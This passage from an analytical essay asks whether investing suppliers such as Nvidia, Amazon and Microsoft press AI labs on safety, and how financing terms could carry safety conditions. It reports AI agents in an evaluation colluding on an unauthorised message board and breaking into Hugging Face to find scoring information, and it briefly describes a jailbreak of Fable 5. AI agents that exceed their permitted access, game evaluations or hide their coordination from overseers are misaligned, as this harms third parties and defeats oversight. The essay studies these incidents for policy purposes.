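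| Duty to buy | None in writing | 70% of equipment and services | Almost only Nvidia systems at the Ohio site for 20 years |
| Supplier's sales | Seeking new markets after the war | Struggling to meet quarterly targets | Limited by supply |

Nvidia could not reorganise OpenAI as Pierre du Pont reorganised GM. Its stake is much smaller and probably carries no votes, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. Anthropic's trust and non-voting shares would also prevent Nvidia from reorganising Anthropic.

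Nvidia's motives also differ from du Pont's. Du Pont had more at stake as an owner than as a seller, but Nvidia's gross profit on a single gigawatt of chips would match the cost of its OpenAI shares. If Nvidia gained the kind of influence du Pont had, it would have more reason than du Pont did to use it to increase sales.

Nvidia's commitments are larger relative to its sales than Lucent's were, but the usual reply to comparisons with Lucent is that Nvidia can afford them. Lucent was running out of cash, and in February 2001 it had to arrange $6.5 billion of emergency financing, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*. Nvidia's operations brought in roughly $74 billion of cash in the six months to July 2026. Its guarantees and similar commitments come to about $170 billion, or 40% of a year's sales, while Lucent's $8.1 billion was about 21% of its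 1999 revenue. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia would pay only if its customers ran into trouble, and its largest guarantee covers 20 years of leases that have not yet begun.

The chip shortage probably protects Nvidia's customers more than Nvidia's cash does. While other buyers are waiting, Nvidia has no need to force chips on a customer that can't use them. Lucent put the most pressure on Winstar when Lucent was short of sales. Nvidia could be in the same position if demand fell, because it has $390 billion of supply commitments to meet. Nvidia has promised to pay for unrented capacity, but it reports the sale at once and would pay for the empty capacity over about six years, so a sales team behind on its quarterly target might still be tempted to oversell.

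Cheap used equipment would make things worse. Colette Kress has argued that other customers could take over a failed partner's computing capacity. That holds while chips are scarce, but Nortel's lenders and managers could have said much the same of NETtel's network in 1999, before dozens of similar networks came up for sale.

The AI cloud companies, which have fewer other backers, resemble Winstar more closely than the labs do. If Nvidia told one of them to check the safety practices of the labs it serves, the company would probably agree, just as Winstar agreed to buy software it had no use for.

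## What investing suppliers did when a lab's safety was at issue

Du Pont and Lucent each used their hold over a customer mainly to sell it more. Since 2022, safety questions have arisen at least six times at AI labs in which a supplier had invested. There is no public sign that any supplier responded by withholding chips, computing or investment from the lab. Some acted in other ways. For example, a warning from Amazon helped take Anthropic's best public model off the market for nearly three weeks.

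### Microsoft and OpenAI

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft described the process in a document for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. If a model passed an agreed capability threshold, staff had to give the board a record of the risks they had found and what they had done about them. The board reviewed GPT-4, among other models.

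The safety board gave Microsoft, an investing supplier, a formal part in safety decisions, but Microsoft skipped the board's review. In late 2022 it ran a small test in India of a new version of Bing, its search engine, using an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had not waited for the safety board's approval. Microsoft's spokesman at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, he confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the lapse only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

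Microsoft knew far more about the model than any outsider and knew that the review existed, but it had a product to launch and pushed towards less caution. Bing had a small share of the search market, and Microsoft saw a chance to take business from Google. A customer with the same early access but no shares in OpenAI would have felt much the same temptation, so the stake explains little by itself. Microsoft may also have considered the test too small to need a review. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the new Bing to the public, which suggests that Microsoft was in more of a hurry than OpenAI.

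The second episode began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on the board, found out just before the public did. Within three days Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would lead a new research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him, citing an assurance that Microsoft had jobs for all of them. The board gave way and Altman returned. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left, and Microsoft received an observer seat on the board.

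Microsoft's influence here came from its computing and its licence to OpenAI's technology, not from its shares. The computing and the licence would have allowed the same people to continue much the same work at another company.

The effect on safety is harder to judge. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A law firm's review for OpenAI concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts are compatible, since directors who can't rely on what a chief executive tells them can't oversee safety. Microsoft had obvious reasons to act that were unrelated to opposing caution, since its products depended on OpenAI and OpenAI's staff were about to leave. Many of those staff also stood to gain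 from a planned share sale. Still, within a week, a supplier had helped defeat the only body with the authority to overrule OpenAI's managers.

### Nvidia, Anthropic and chip exports

Anthropic has long argued for strict limits on selling advanced AI chips to China because it considers such sales a danger to security and to American companies. Nvidia wants to sell there and has opposed such limits. In May 2025 an Nvidia spokesman accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling. That November, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which gave each company a reason to soften its criticism of the other's position.

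Neither company publicly changed its position. Two months after the deal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer at Davos that selling such chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang kept seeking permission to sell them.

Some speculated that Nvidia would retaliate. In March 2026 Huang said that the opportunity to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic would close once they went public, and PC Perspective's *Is NVIDIA Souring On OpenAI and Anthropic?* (2026) suggested that Amodei's remarks at Davos might have prompted this. Huang's own explanation is plausible, because private funding rounds end once a company lists. Nvidia also bought more Anthropic shares at the November listing, which doesn't look like retaliation.

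Nvidia's investment evidently did not keep Anthropic quiet about exports. But Anthropic could speak out relatively easily, because the investment would buy at most about 3% of the company at its valuation at the time, and Anthropic did not depend on Nvidia's chips. A smaller lab that relied on Nvidia for both chips and credit might have kept quiet, and nobody would have noticed.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

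In early 2026 Anthropic itself insisted on a restriction, so the test was whether its suppliers would help it resist pressure to drop it. The lab wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label the company a "supply-chain risk".

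The contract at stake was reportedly worth about $200 million, only roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue (Mathews, 2026, *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*). The label was a much bigger threat. Hegseth said it would require every government contractor to stop using Claude in any part of its business, though Anthropic disputed that he had the power to demand this.

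Anthropic's suppliers could understand the dispute from public information, and at least one also had inside information. *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Amodei discussed the matter with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the lab came up in his meeting with Hegseth, according to two people cited in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Amazon had plenty to lose if Anthropic suffered, because the lab is the largest user of its Trainium chips and one of its biggest investments. But Amazon also sells cloud services to the government, including the classified service through which Anthropic first reached the military. Jassy's silence may not have been disloyal, since one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing,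 and another feared that speaking up would make the administration angrier.

In public, the suppliers mostly spoke through trade groups. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon and Nvidia, wrote on 4 March that it was concerned about the proposed supply-chain risk label, but did not name Anthropic. Other groups, whose members include Google, asked Trump to reconsider (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label*, 2026). Some Google employees went further than the company and joined OpenAI staff in filing a court brief supporting Anthropic. The brief came from more than 30 staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026).

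Microsoft was the only one of the four investing suppliers to file its own brief. It asked a federal court in California to suspend the label for existing contracts, as Reuters' *Anthropic gains Microsoft's backing in Pentagon Court battle* (2026) reported. Microsoft openly cited its own interest, arguing that without a suspension it would have to "act immediately to alter existing product and contract configurations" with the department, according to MLex's *Microsoft backs Anthropic bid for restraining order against supply chain risk designation* (2026).

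Microsoft sold the Pentagon products that contained Claude, and this explains its defence of Anthropic in court better than the size of its investment does. It had agreed to invest at most $5 billion, far less than Amazon or Google had at stake. If the size of a shareholding determined how hard a supplier defended a lab, we would expect Amazon to have gone to court first.

Huang was the least sympathetic to Anthropic in public. Before Hegseth's deadline, he said both sides had reasonable perspectives and that a failure to agree was "not the end of the world", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says conflict between Pentagon and Anthropic*. On 19 March, only four months after Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic, he was asked how the lab could have handled the negotiations better. He replied that "warning is good, scaring is less good", as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s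 Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) reported. According to the financial site Parameter, he also argued that private companies should not block lawful uses of AI by the government in national security, which is close to the Pentagon's own position.

*Amazon, Google And Microsoft Keep Anthropic AI For Clients* (Haider, 2026) reports that all three companies kept selling Claude to their cloud customers after the label became official, except for defence work. This mattered a good deal to Anthropic, which makes most of its money from businesses, and it also protected the cloud companies' own revenue. Overall, the suppliers defended Anthropic's freedom to sell Claude but said almost nothing in favour of the limits on its use.

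Anthropic's financial investors tried persuasion. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were in touch with its executives, and several investors told Reuters they wanted a settlement. One person complained of "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others backed Amodei or thought he could no longer back down without losing the employees and customers who admired him for refusing. Mathews found six investors similarly divided, and noted that the largest would have more influence than the roughly 270 others.

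If any of the large investors pressed Amodei to drop the limits, it didn't work. Anthropic sued. A judge in California found in August that a parallel designation had been retaliation, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). By then the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies.

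### Amazon and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Three months after the Pentagon dispute peaked, Amazon took a step that a supplier worried only about its stake would have avoided. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The model was a version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had extra safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

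Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved, gives the clearest account of what happened next. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs.

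Other accounts differ on how far Amazon acted on its own initiative. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes an urgent call on Thursday night to share a report. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Amazon's own statement fits the second account better but doesn't confirm it. Its spokesperson said that, as a leading cloud provider, Amazon often hears from governments that want advice on security risks, and that it doesn't disclose those discussions.

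Whether Amazon went to the government unprompted about its own investment or only answered a question matters for judging its motives. It had less choice if it was asked, because the government is a large customer and regulator, and hiding a known flaw from it would be dangerous if the flaw came out later.

On Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic, government officials gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That evening the Commerce Department ordered it to get approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. Export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

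The administration and the lab gave very different accounts of what led to the dispute. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had reported the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports this account, in which the government then acted "reluctantly". An official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and had released the model anyway. Relations were already poor. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

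Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release and had given it no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. By this account, the jailbreak let users do routine defensive work that Fable's safeguards blocked only as a margin of safety. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it.

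Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that Amazon was wrong to raise it. Within two days of the launch, Amazon's researchers had shown that the safeguards separating the public from a very capable hacking model could fail, and they couldn't know how much further someone else might get.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

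Amazon's influence came from competent testing and the ability to reach a cabinet member by phone, not from its shares or its sales. Fable 5 was on general release, so Amazon's researchers did not need a stake to test it. Amazon had received early access to the previous Mythos model, but so had Google, Nvidia, Apple and the security company CrowdStrike, as the Miami Herald noted, because they run software that attackers would want to break into. None of these accounts describes Amazon threatening to withhold computing or removing Fable from its own cloud service before the order.

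Amazon had money at risk. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which a funding round had just valued at $965 billion. If Amazon already owned about 14.6% of Anthropic, as it did at the November listing, its stake was worth roughly $140 billion, and each 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost it $1.4 billion. In the quarter that included the episode, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). That was nearly twice its operating income of $27.5 billion.

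This episode is stronger evidence than any other against the idea that a large stake keeps a supplier quiet, but it would be stronger still if Jassy had known what would follow. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls, which no American government had ever used to stop a model already in wide public use. He may have thought he was passing on a technical problem that Anthropic would fix in a few days. According to Axios, at least five other companies were calling too, so Amazon can't have been sure that silence would protect its investment.

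Amazon also had reasons to speak that had little to do with owning part of Anthropic. It runs a large part of the world's computing and would be a target for anyone who used Fable to attack. It sold access to Anthropic's models through its own cloud, so it could have shared the blame. It had also invested in OpenAI, which might have gained some of Fable's customers, although nobody has produced evidence that this influenced Jassy. Finally, it wanted good relations with the administration, which is consistent with Jassy's refusal to defend Anthropic's limits to Hegseth in March and his decision to tell Bessent about a flaw in Anthropic's safeguards in June. The two acts had opposite implications for safety, but in both he avoided putting Amazon between the lab and the government.

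Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations, and some of its employees joked that the company had "snitched". It still helped review the evidence and, with Microsoft, Google and other partners, began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Three of Anthropic's investing suppliers are therefore helping to write a safety standard for it, in their role as companies that test and host its models. The proposal does not tie their money or chips to the result.

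Jassy's wider concern had less effect. He had told Bessent that all the leading models worried him, but an American official told The Information that the government was unlikely to place similar restrictions on other labs, Reuters reported.

### Nvidia, OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

Nvidia had already drawn back from OpenAI once in 2026. Early in the year, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia's planned investment had stalled, and that Huang disliked OpenAI's approach to business and worried about the competition OpenAI faced from Alphabet and Anthropic (Ma, 2026). Huang denied being unhappy with OpenAI and said the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026). Even if the press reports were right, the doubts they described were commercial. Nvidia then cut its planned investment by 70%, which shows that a supplier can pull back from a lab, but safety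 does not seem to have been the reason.

A better test came that July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

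Nvidia had a financial interest in both sides, as it had been a shareholder in Hugging Face since 2023. It was also in an unusually good position to ask for something, because it was still negotiating the Ohio guarantee and had not yet promised anything.

Nvidia signed in August, with no safety condition in the published terms. It is unclear whether Nvidia had seen METR's findings by then.

The guarantee was less than half the size that reporters had described in July. Nvidia's option to support the second half of the site would account for most of the difference, and its shareholders had reason to prefer a smaller guarantee, so the reduction is weak evidence that the break-in influenced Nvidia. If Nvidia takes up the option, it will have had plenty of time to read METR's report, so the terms of the second guarantee should be better evidence of whether safety concerns affect its support.

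In September Nvidia agreed to buy all of Hugging Face, reportedly for about $13 billion. The deal makes commercial sense because developers choose models on Hugging Face, and Nvidia would like those models to run best on its chips. If the Justice Department allows the purchase, Nvidia will own a company that OpenAI's agents attacked, which will give it a direct reason to want such agents under control. But it will also decide whether Hugging Face seeks compensation from OpenAI.

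If Hugging Face won a $500 million claim against OpenAI, Nvidia would collect the $500 million and lose around $17.5 million on its roughly 3.5% stake in OpenAI. The stake should therefore hardly deter Nvidia from pursuing a good claim, though Nvidia might hesitate to annoy a customer that plans to install several gigawatts of its systems.

A few weeks after the agreement, Huang promised to cut off unsafe customers. There is no sign that Nvidia reduced its supplies to OpenAI before or after that promise. He may have considered the break-in a fixable accident, or thought OpenAI's response was good enough. Either view is defensible, but it means that an intrusion by hundreds of a lab's agents into another company was not serious enough to meet whatever standard he had in mind for cutting off a customer.

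### Who decides at Nvidia

That standard was Huang's own, and he was not at Nvidia to apply it for ten days in November. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia gave no reason. Kress became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a former head of Synopsys, became the board's first chair. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the resignation to two weeks of press reports about Huang's personal relationships and a possible espionage risk. None of this concerned AI safety or Nvidia's investments in labs.

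The board promised that "customer commitments" would continue without interruption. Nobody at Nvidia said whether Huang's commitment to cut off unsafe customers would still apply. Kress's remarks to analysts that month were about supply, guarantees and growth.

Huang's return on 22 November probably restored his promise, but his absence had shown how little supported it. Nvidia's contracts, shareholdings and guarantees continued unchanged when he left as chief executive, because they belong to the company. He had made the promise only in an interview, so it lapsed when he left. A lab deciding how seriously to take it would also have to guess how long Huang will stay this time, and whether the board, which now has its own chair, would let him turn away a customer worth tens of billions of dollars.

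### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

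Nvidia did not expect this to cost it much, and Kress repeated the company's growth forecast the following day. That is reasonable in Anthropic's case, because a lab that postpones a training run for six weeks must still pay for the computing it reserved, and it can use the machines to serve customers or run smaller experiments. Amazon and Google should also lose little. If they accept a delay this short calmly, that would not be evidence that they put safety ahead of sales.

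OpenAI's proposal would be a harder test for suppliers. If labs agreed to stop at a given level of ability until their safeguards caught up, they might cancel some of the larger data centres they have planned. Suppliers would then have to choose between supporting a restraint their own customers had asked for and protecting orders already in their forecasts. The proposal is only five days old, so it is too early to expect that choice to show up in their contracts or lobbying.

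### Persuasion in private

A supplier that privately persuades a lab to test for another month, or to hurry, has no reason to announce it, and neither does the lab, so there is little public record of such persuasion. Jassy's conversations with Hegseth, Bessent and Amodei became public only because other people described them to reporters, and Amazon's policy is not to discuss its conversations with governments.

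The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often suppliers intervene. If one private warning in ten reached the press and suppliers had given labs five, there would be a 59% chance that outsiders had heard of none. Interventions that end in a public fight are also much more likely to become known than those in which the lab agrees.

Refusals to supply are easier to detect than private warnings. If a supplier refused a large order, the lab would have to find other chips, tell its lenders and perhaps delay a model, and it would have good reason to complain. No refusals are known, so they have probably been rare or have not happened. The lack of known private warnings is very weak evidence that suppliers gave none.

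| Episode | What the supplier did | Route | Effect on caution | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI: Bing test in India, 2022 | Tested an early GPT-4 without the joint board's review | Early access to the model | Less | Competition with Google; a small test |
| Microsoft and OpenAI: Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff | Computing, money and a licence to the technology | Probably less, by weakening the board | Protecting products that relied on OpenAI |
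| Nvidia and Anthropic: chip exports, from November 2025 | Kept its position, as Anthropic did | Public argument | None visible | Anthropic depended little on Nvidia |
| Amazon, Google and Nvidia: Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Supported Anthropic mainly through trade groups; Jassy reportedly declined to take its side | Lobbying and private talks | Little help for the lab's limits | Government business; Anthropic's reported request for silence |
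| Microsoft: Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Filed a brief for Anthropic | Court | Some indirect help for the lab's limits | Its own defence contracts |
| Amazon and Anthropic: Fable 5, June 2026 | Reported a jailbreak to Anthropic and the government | Testing and political access | More, though its value is disputed | Its own exposure to attacks; a possible government request |
| Nvidia and OpenAI: Hugging Face, July to September 2026 | Signed the Ohio guarantee, then agreed to buy Hugging Face | Credit and acquisition | None visible | Commercial plans already under way; unpublished terms |
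| Nvidia: the labs' announcements, 30 November 2026 | Repeated its growth forecast | None | None visible | A short delay costs suppliers little |

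## Financing terms that could carry safety conditions, and ways to remove the conflict

No supplier in those episodes is known to have had a contractual right to slow a lab down on safety grounds. A supplier could write such a right into its next deal, or reduce its financial interest in the lab so that it would lose less if it acted on safety concerns.

Heim and colleagues propose regulating labs through cloud companies, relying on those companies' control of their machines. A supplier that buys a lab's shares or guarantees its rent could also attach conditions to that financing, as banks have long done with loans.

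### Attaching conditions to the money

A supplier buying $10 billion of a lab's shares could agree to pay only after an outside assessor has tested the lab's strongest model. Lawyers call this a condition precedent. It works only once, because the supplier has nothing left to withhold after it pays. Four instalments of $2.5 billion, each due only after a new audit, would give the supplier leverage for longer.

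Withholding an instalment can cost the supplier money if the companies fix the share price at the start. Suppose the agreed price values the lab at $800 billion, and the lab is worth $1 trillion by the time it fails its third audit. The withheld $2.5 billion would have bought shares now worth about $3.1 billion, so enforcing the condition costs the supplier about $0.6 billion. The supplier would lose nothing if each instalment bought shares at the current price.

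The contract could also require the lab to report serious incidents within, say, three days. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks, which could help define "serious". The reports should probably go to the assessor, who would tell the supplier only whether the lab had kept its promises. Otherwise the supplier might learn things that would help its own AI business, or that would legally bar it from trading a listed lab's shares.

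Covenants could govern the lab's conduct between audits. They need remedies that scale with the severity of the breach, because a supplier that can only end the deal will rarely do so. If the lab reported an incident late, it might have to pay for an inspection. If it left a security flaw unfixed for 90 days, it might pay a higher fee for its guarantee. The supplier would withhold new funding only if the lab refused to fix a serious breach.

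A chipmaker could leave it to outside assessors to judge how well a lab has tested a model, since it may not be a good judge itself. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed that outsiders can examine a lab's agents in detail, and Microsoft and OpenAI have already agreed to let an expert panel settle a technical question. Deciding who picks and pays the assessor is harder. An assessor that hopes for more work from the lab has a reason to be lenient, so the chipmaker might choose one from an agreed list and bill the lab. Even an honest assessor could pass a dangerous model, because the tests are still unreliable.

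### A guarantee that grows phase by phase

Suppose the hypothetical $800 billion lab wants a campus built in eight phases of half a gigawatt each. At roughly the Ohio rates, the supplier would guarantee up to $12.5 billion of rent per phase and sell $20 billion of chips to fill it, for a gross profit of $15 billion. The supplier also owns 4% of the lab. Before construction starts on each phase, the lab must produce an outside safety assessment that is less than six months old and covers its strongest model, even if only the lab's own staff use that model.

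The lab passes its first three assessments but fails the one before phase four, because the assessor finds that its agents can break out of their test environment. The first three phases continue with their guarantees intact, and the lab has 90 days to fix the fault and try again. If it passes, phase four starts about three months late. If it fails again, the supplier withdraws its offer for phase four, and the lab may look for another guarantor and fill the building with another company's chips.

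Refusing phase four costs the supplier $1.5 billion of gross profit if other buyers take 90% of the chips. If the lab loses 5% of its value, the supplier loses another $1.6 billion on its shares. The total of $3.1 billion is about a fifth of the profit on one phase. By refusing, the supplier also avoids another $12.5 billion of possible rent.

A threat to withhold the phase-four guarantee is more believable than a threat to cancel the first three. Nobody has yet lent or built anything for phase four, so the supplier only has to decline to sign. Cancelling the first three guarantees would free the supplier from up to $37.5 billion of liability, but it would also make the landlord's lenders distrust the supplier's next guarantee and might bankrupt a lab whose shares the supplier owns. The lab would know this and doubt that the supplier would cancel. The lenders would probably have rejected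 a right to cancel anyway, as they would have in Ohio.

This kind of condition works slowly. A lab that fails its assessment in March can still release its model in April, and loses only computing it would have used two or three years later. The threat is also weaker if chips are plentiful when the assessment is due. If nobody else wanted the phase-four chips, refusing to sell them to the lab would cost the supplier $16.6 billion, so it would be tempted to accept a doubtful pass. The supplier would also lose its leverage after phase eight unless the same condition applied to later upgrades.

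A supplier might also waive a breach, much as Lucent put off making Winstar refinance its debt. The phased guarantee makes quiet leniency a little harder because the supplier would have to sign a waiver rather than overlook the failure. The contract could require the supplier to publish any waiver within days. But the two companies could still rewrite the contract unless they gave a third party, such as the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, a veto over waivers.

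Nvidia could try this with its option on the second half of the Ohio site, for which NVIDIA (2026) has already named OpenAI as the customer.

### The Equator Principles

Banks have a similar system, the Equator Principles, which ten banks launched in 2003. Under it, lenders attach environmental and social conditions to loans for large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. The current text, Equator Principles (2020), applies to project finance for projects costing $10 million or more, and to some larger corporate loans.

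The bank sorts a project into one of three categories by the harm it could do. In the most serious category, the borrower must assess the likely damage and write a plan to limit it, and an independent consultant reviews the work. The borrower promises in the loan contract to follow the plan and to report at least once a year. Outside experts check the reports for as long as the loan lasts. If the borrower breaks a promise, the bank works with it on a remedy and may declare a default unless the borrower fixes the problem within a grace period.

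The Principles reached most of the market, partly because banks influenced one another. *Self regulation in sustainable finance* (2019) found this influence by studying which banks lent together. Of the 25 biggest arrangers of project loans in 2012, 20 had signed, according to Weber and Acheta's *The Equator Principles* (2016). BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks, counted 126 signatories in June 2026 in *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026), down from 138, after many banks, particularly American ones, left in 2024.

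The most encouraging evidence comes from four large American banks that joined between 2003 and 2006. In *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, Amiram, Gavious and colleagues compared these banks' ordinary corporate loans, before and after joining, with similar loans from banks that joined later or not at all. After joining, the four banks were about 19 percentage points more likely to include an environmental covenant. Their borrowers' emissions scores rose by about 8 points out of 100 relative to other borrowers, and the interest margin on their loans fell by about a fifth of the average margin.

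Amiram and colleagues also found that banks and borrowers more often renegotiated loans with these covenants or ended them early, and interpreted this as enforcement. That may be right, but a bank can also renegotiate to forgive a breach, and a borrower can end a loan early by moving to a less demanding lender. The scores also measure harm indirectly, and only about a sixth of the loans went to borrowers with scores.

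Evidence about the projects themselves is less favourable. Eshet (2017), in *Sustainable finance?*, found that members took part in no fewer extremely hazardous projects than other banks, and in more after joining than before. The increase may only mean that members were financing more projects of every kind, but the comparison with non-members gives no sign that the Principles kept money from the worst projects. Weber and Acheta, who interviewed project financiers and studied signatories' reports, concluded that banks joined mainly for their reputation and to manage risk, and changed little.

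Both sets of findings could be right. A bank can add covenants to thousands of corporate loans and still finance a destructive dam. A chip supplier might likewise get labs to write better incident reports without ever turning away an important lab.

Checks on the banks themselves are fairly weak. BankTrack examined 37 high-risk projects in 2020 and could not find evidence of both a consultation process and a complaints procedure for 24 of them, although the Principles call for both. Banks need a client's consent to publish a project's name, so many projects stay anonymous. A chip supplier that copied this rule would let the lab decide whether outsiders could learn about the safety condition.

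*Project financing in vanishing forests* (Cojoianu, Faour and colleagues, 2026) matched 3,793 projects in 115 countries with the loans that paid for them to test whether banks charge more for projects that threaten nature. Banks charged more only if they had nature policies of their own and the project was within about 1.5 kilometres of a protected area. Among loans for projects within 200 metres, a 10-point rise in the share of lead banks with such policies was associated with a 6.6% higher interest margin. A margin of 2 percentage points would rise to about 2.13, which would rarely stop a company from building a mine.

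The same banks charged more where forest had already disappeared, but did so much less consistently where it disappeared after they lent. Cojoianu and colleagues point out that a bank sets its margin at signing and can't adjust it for later damage, and they suggest covenants tied to satellite measurements of forest cover. A guarantee for an AI lab has the same problem. Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee in 2026, before anyone could assess the models OpenAI will train there.

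### Loans tied to sustainability targets

In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate changes depending on whether the borrower meets targets, such as a cut in emissions. A supplier could similarly charge a lab less for a guarantee while the lab passes its safety assessments.

The results of sustainability-linked loans are mostly disappointing. Auzepy, Bannier and Martin (2023), in *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?*, found that only some of the targets gave borrowers a credible reason to change, and that borrowers did not improve significantly. Shin (2023) also found no improvement and no lower interest rates, although the lenders attracted more deposits. *Who benefits from sustainability linked loans* (2026) reports that this benefit later reversed, as depositors withdrew money amid growing worries about greenwashing. Some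 other studies find better environmental scores after such loans, so the question is not settled.

In *ESG Lending*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared borrowers that published the details of their targets with borrowers that did not. Those that published kept performing well, while the others got worse after receiving the loan. Publication may not have caused the difference, because a company that expects to miss its targets has a reason to hide them. Even so, outsiders could treat a lab's wish to keep its safety targets secret as a warning sign.

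A small price change would also have little effect on a large lab. If the lab paid a yearly fee on the $12.5 billion guarantee and a failed assessment raised it by half a percentage point, the lab would pay an extra $62.5 million a year. A lab that expected an early release to add $100 billion to its value would pay the higher fee. It would find a refusal to provide the next phase of financing much harder to ignore.

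### Other sources of money, and private power

A lab that dislikes a supplier's conditions can look for another backer. *Credit Substitution in Sustainable Finance* (Gözlügöl, 2025) describes the general problem. When one financier leaves over environmental concerns, the company often replaces it cheaply, and the risk moves to a lender that cares less. Gözlügöl argues that substitution is easy because one lender's money is much like another's.

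Nvidia's chips are less interchangeable than money, so a supplier that offers chips and credit together is harder to replace than a bank. That advantage lasts only as long as the chip shortage and the lab's reliance on Nvidia's software. A supplier could also offer better financing terms to labs that accept its conditions. *The impact of equator principles on project loans* (Power and Tandja-M., 2025) found, as Amiram and colleagues did, that borrowers paid lower interest margins to banks that had adopted the Equator Principles. A lab might accept audits in return for a cheaper guarantee, though the most willing labs would probably be the careful ones.

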